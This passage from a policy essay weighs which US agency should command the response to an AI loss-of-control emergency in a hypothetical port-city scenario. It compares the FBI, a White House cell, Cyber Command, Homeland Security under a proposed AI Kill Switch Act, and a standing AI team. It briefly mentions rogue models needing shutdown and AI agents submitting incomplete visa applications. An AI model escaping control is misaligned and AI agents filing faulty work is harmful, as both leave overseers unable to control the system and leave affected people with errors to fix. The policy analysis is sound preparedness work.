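Most proposals for AI emergencies cover what the government should be able to do in much more detail than who should be in charge. The RAND players wanted a detailed response plan, but Smith and colleagues did not recommend a lead agency. They list the intelligence community, which includes part of the FBI, as a source of participants, but not the Departments of Justice or Homeland Security. We can therefore learn little from the exercises about how an Attorney General would have defended the FBI's role.

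An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, a question that comes before the choice of leader. It addresses its recommendations on escalation to developers, AI safety institutes and governments together. Without a threshold, a case would tend to stay with the agency called first, which in the port city is the FBI.

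*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which deals with Britain, comes closest to a general answer. It recommends choosing a lead institution in advance for each class of AI crisis and checking the government's working relationships with AI labs, vendors and allied regulators. Officials can take both steps before a crisis with few resources. The paper cites research showing that governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, rather than beforehand. In the United States, the equivalent of choosing a lead institution would be adding a row for threats from software to FEMA's table of lead agencies.

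### Other ways to arrange the command

The main alternatives differ in speed, legal authority and accountability:

| Who leads | Speed | Legal authority | Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI, as now | Quick to start, slower when it needs other departments | Can investigate and get warrants | Answers to the Attorney General, the courts and Congress |
| White House cell | Quick at settling disputes between departments | Relies on the President's authority over agencies | Answers to the President; his staff rarely testify to Congress |
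| Cyber Command | Quick after approval, which could take hours | Stronger abroad than at home | Answers to the Secretary of Defense and the President, often in secret |
| Homeland Security | Quick only if Congress creates a shutdown power first | Can coordinate, but can't generally order a shutdown | Answers to the President and Congress |
| FBI with a standing AI team | Quick if the team already exists | Each agency keeps its own powers | Clear only if a written agreement names who decides |

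**A White House cell** could build on the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has already given a company instructions. After Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, he said officials "immediately told" the company to help those affected fix their systems. He cited no law that required Anthropic to comply. Such pressure works well if a company wants to cooperate, but poorly if it prefers to wait for legal advice.

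*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, calls for one senior White House official to be accountable for AI risks, with authority to order more testing and convene an emergency response. This would help if the FBI and Homeland Security disagreed about the shutdown. But the official's influence would depend on the President, and an official who learned about decisions only afterward couldn't settle much. Lawfare reported that the National Cyber Director, whose office coordinates cyber policy, got no advance notice when the President postponed an executive order.

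The Force may also lack some relationships it needs. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that public discussion of the group has left out CISA, which experts said could make it harder to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. In the port city, those companies could include the container terminal's operator and the power company.

Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, would be a natural choice if the program were running on a foreign government's computers. It fits much less well when the computers belong to an American cloud company, because searching them looks like police work. Representative Pat Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Pentagon run exercises, plan how to coordinate with AI developers and computing providers in a crisis, and identify gaps in its own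 authority, but it would not put the Pentagon in charge of a domestic response.

Homeland Security would gain the most authority from pending legislation. The Secretary can already take command of the Energy Department's nuclear specialists in an emergency, and the AI Kill Switch Act would add the power to order a shutdown. One official could then control the scientists at the harbor and, indirectly, the data center's computers. That would be closer to a single command than anything in the current plans, although the FBI would still lead the investigation.

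Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority to shut down rogue models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He told Reason that officials would be "far more likely" to misuse it or cause new problems (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). His objection about speed is weaker in the port city, where the government has a day and a half left after the engineer calls. But a hoax could lead the Secretary to shut down a system that hospitals or banks rely on, which makes his worry about misuse harder to dismiss. The bill tries to limit this risk by requiring each order to be proportionate, so the Secretary might first have to restrict the university's account instead of turning off the model for everyone.

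A standing AI team would support the FBI as NEST does in a search for a device. In *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*, the newsletter writer boldlygopod proposes a small response team of government experts and the chief executives and chief scientists of the major AI labs. Unlike NEST, which mostly advises, this team would have the power to act. That calls for caution because executives would help decide whether to turn off their own products or a competitor's. The RAND players suggested either a capability inside the government or a rapid partnership with the labs.

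NEST is an imperfect model because most of its scientists come from laboratories owned by the Energy Department, while the best experts on a commercial AI model work for the company that the FBI may be investigating. Rival companies have experts too, but the developer may not want them to see its records. The core of the team would therefore have to be government staff, perhaps from NIST and the NSA, with company engineers as advisers. Harrigan's amendment includes a way to train such staff through exchanges of at least 90 days between the Pentagon and leading AI labs.

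This arrangement would suit the port city best, because it leaves the device and the accomplices with the FBI and gives the Director independent advice about the program. It could also begin without a new law. The agencies would have to agree in advance that the Director decides when to ask for a shutdown, after hearing from the port commander and the AI team. They would also have to agree that Homeland Security will consult him before using any future shutdown power. If the cloud company refused his request, he would still have to ask a judge to order the shutdown.
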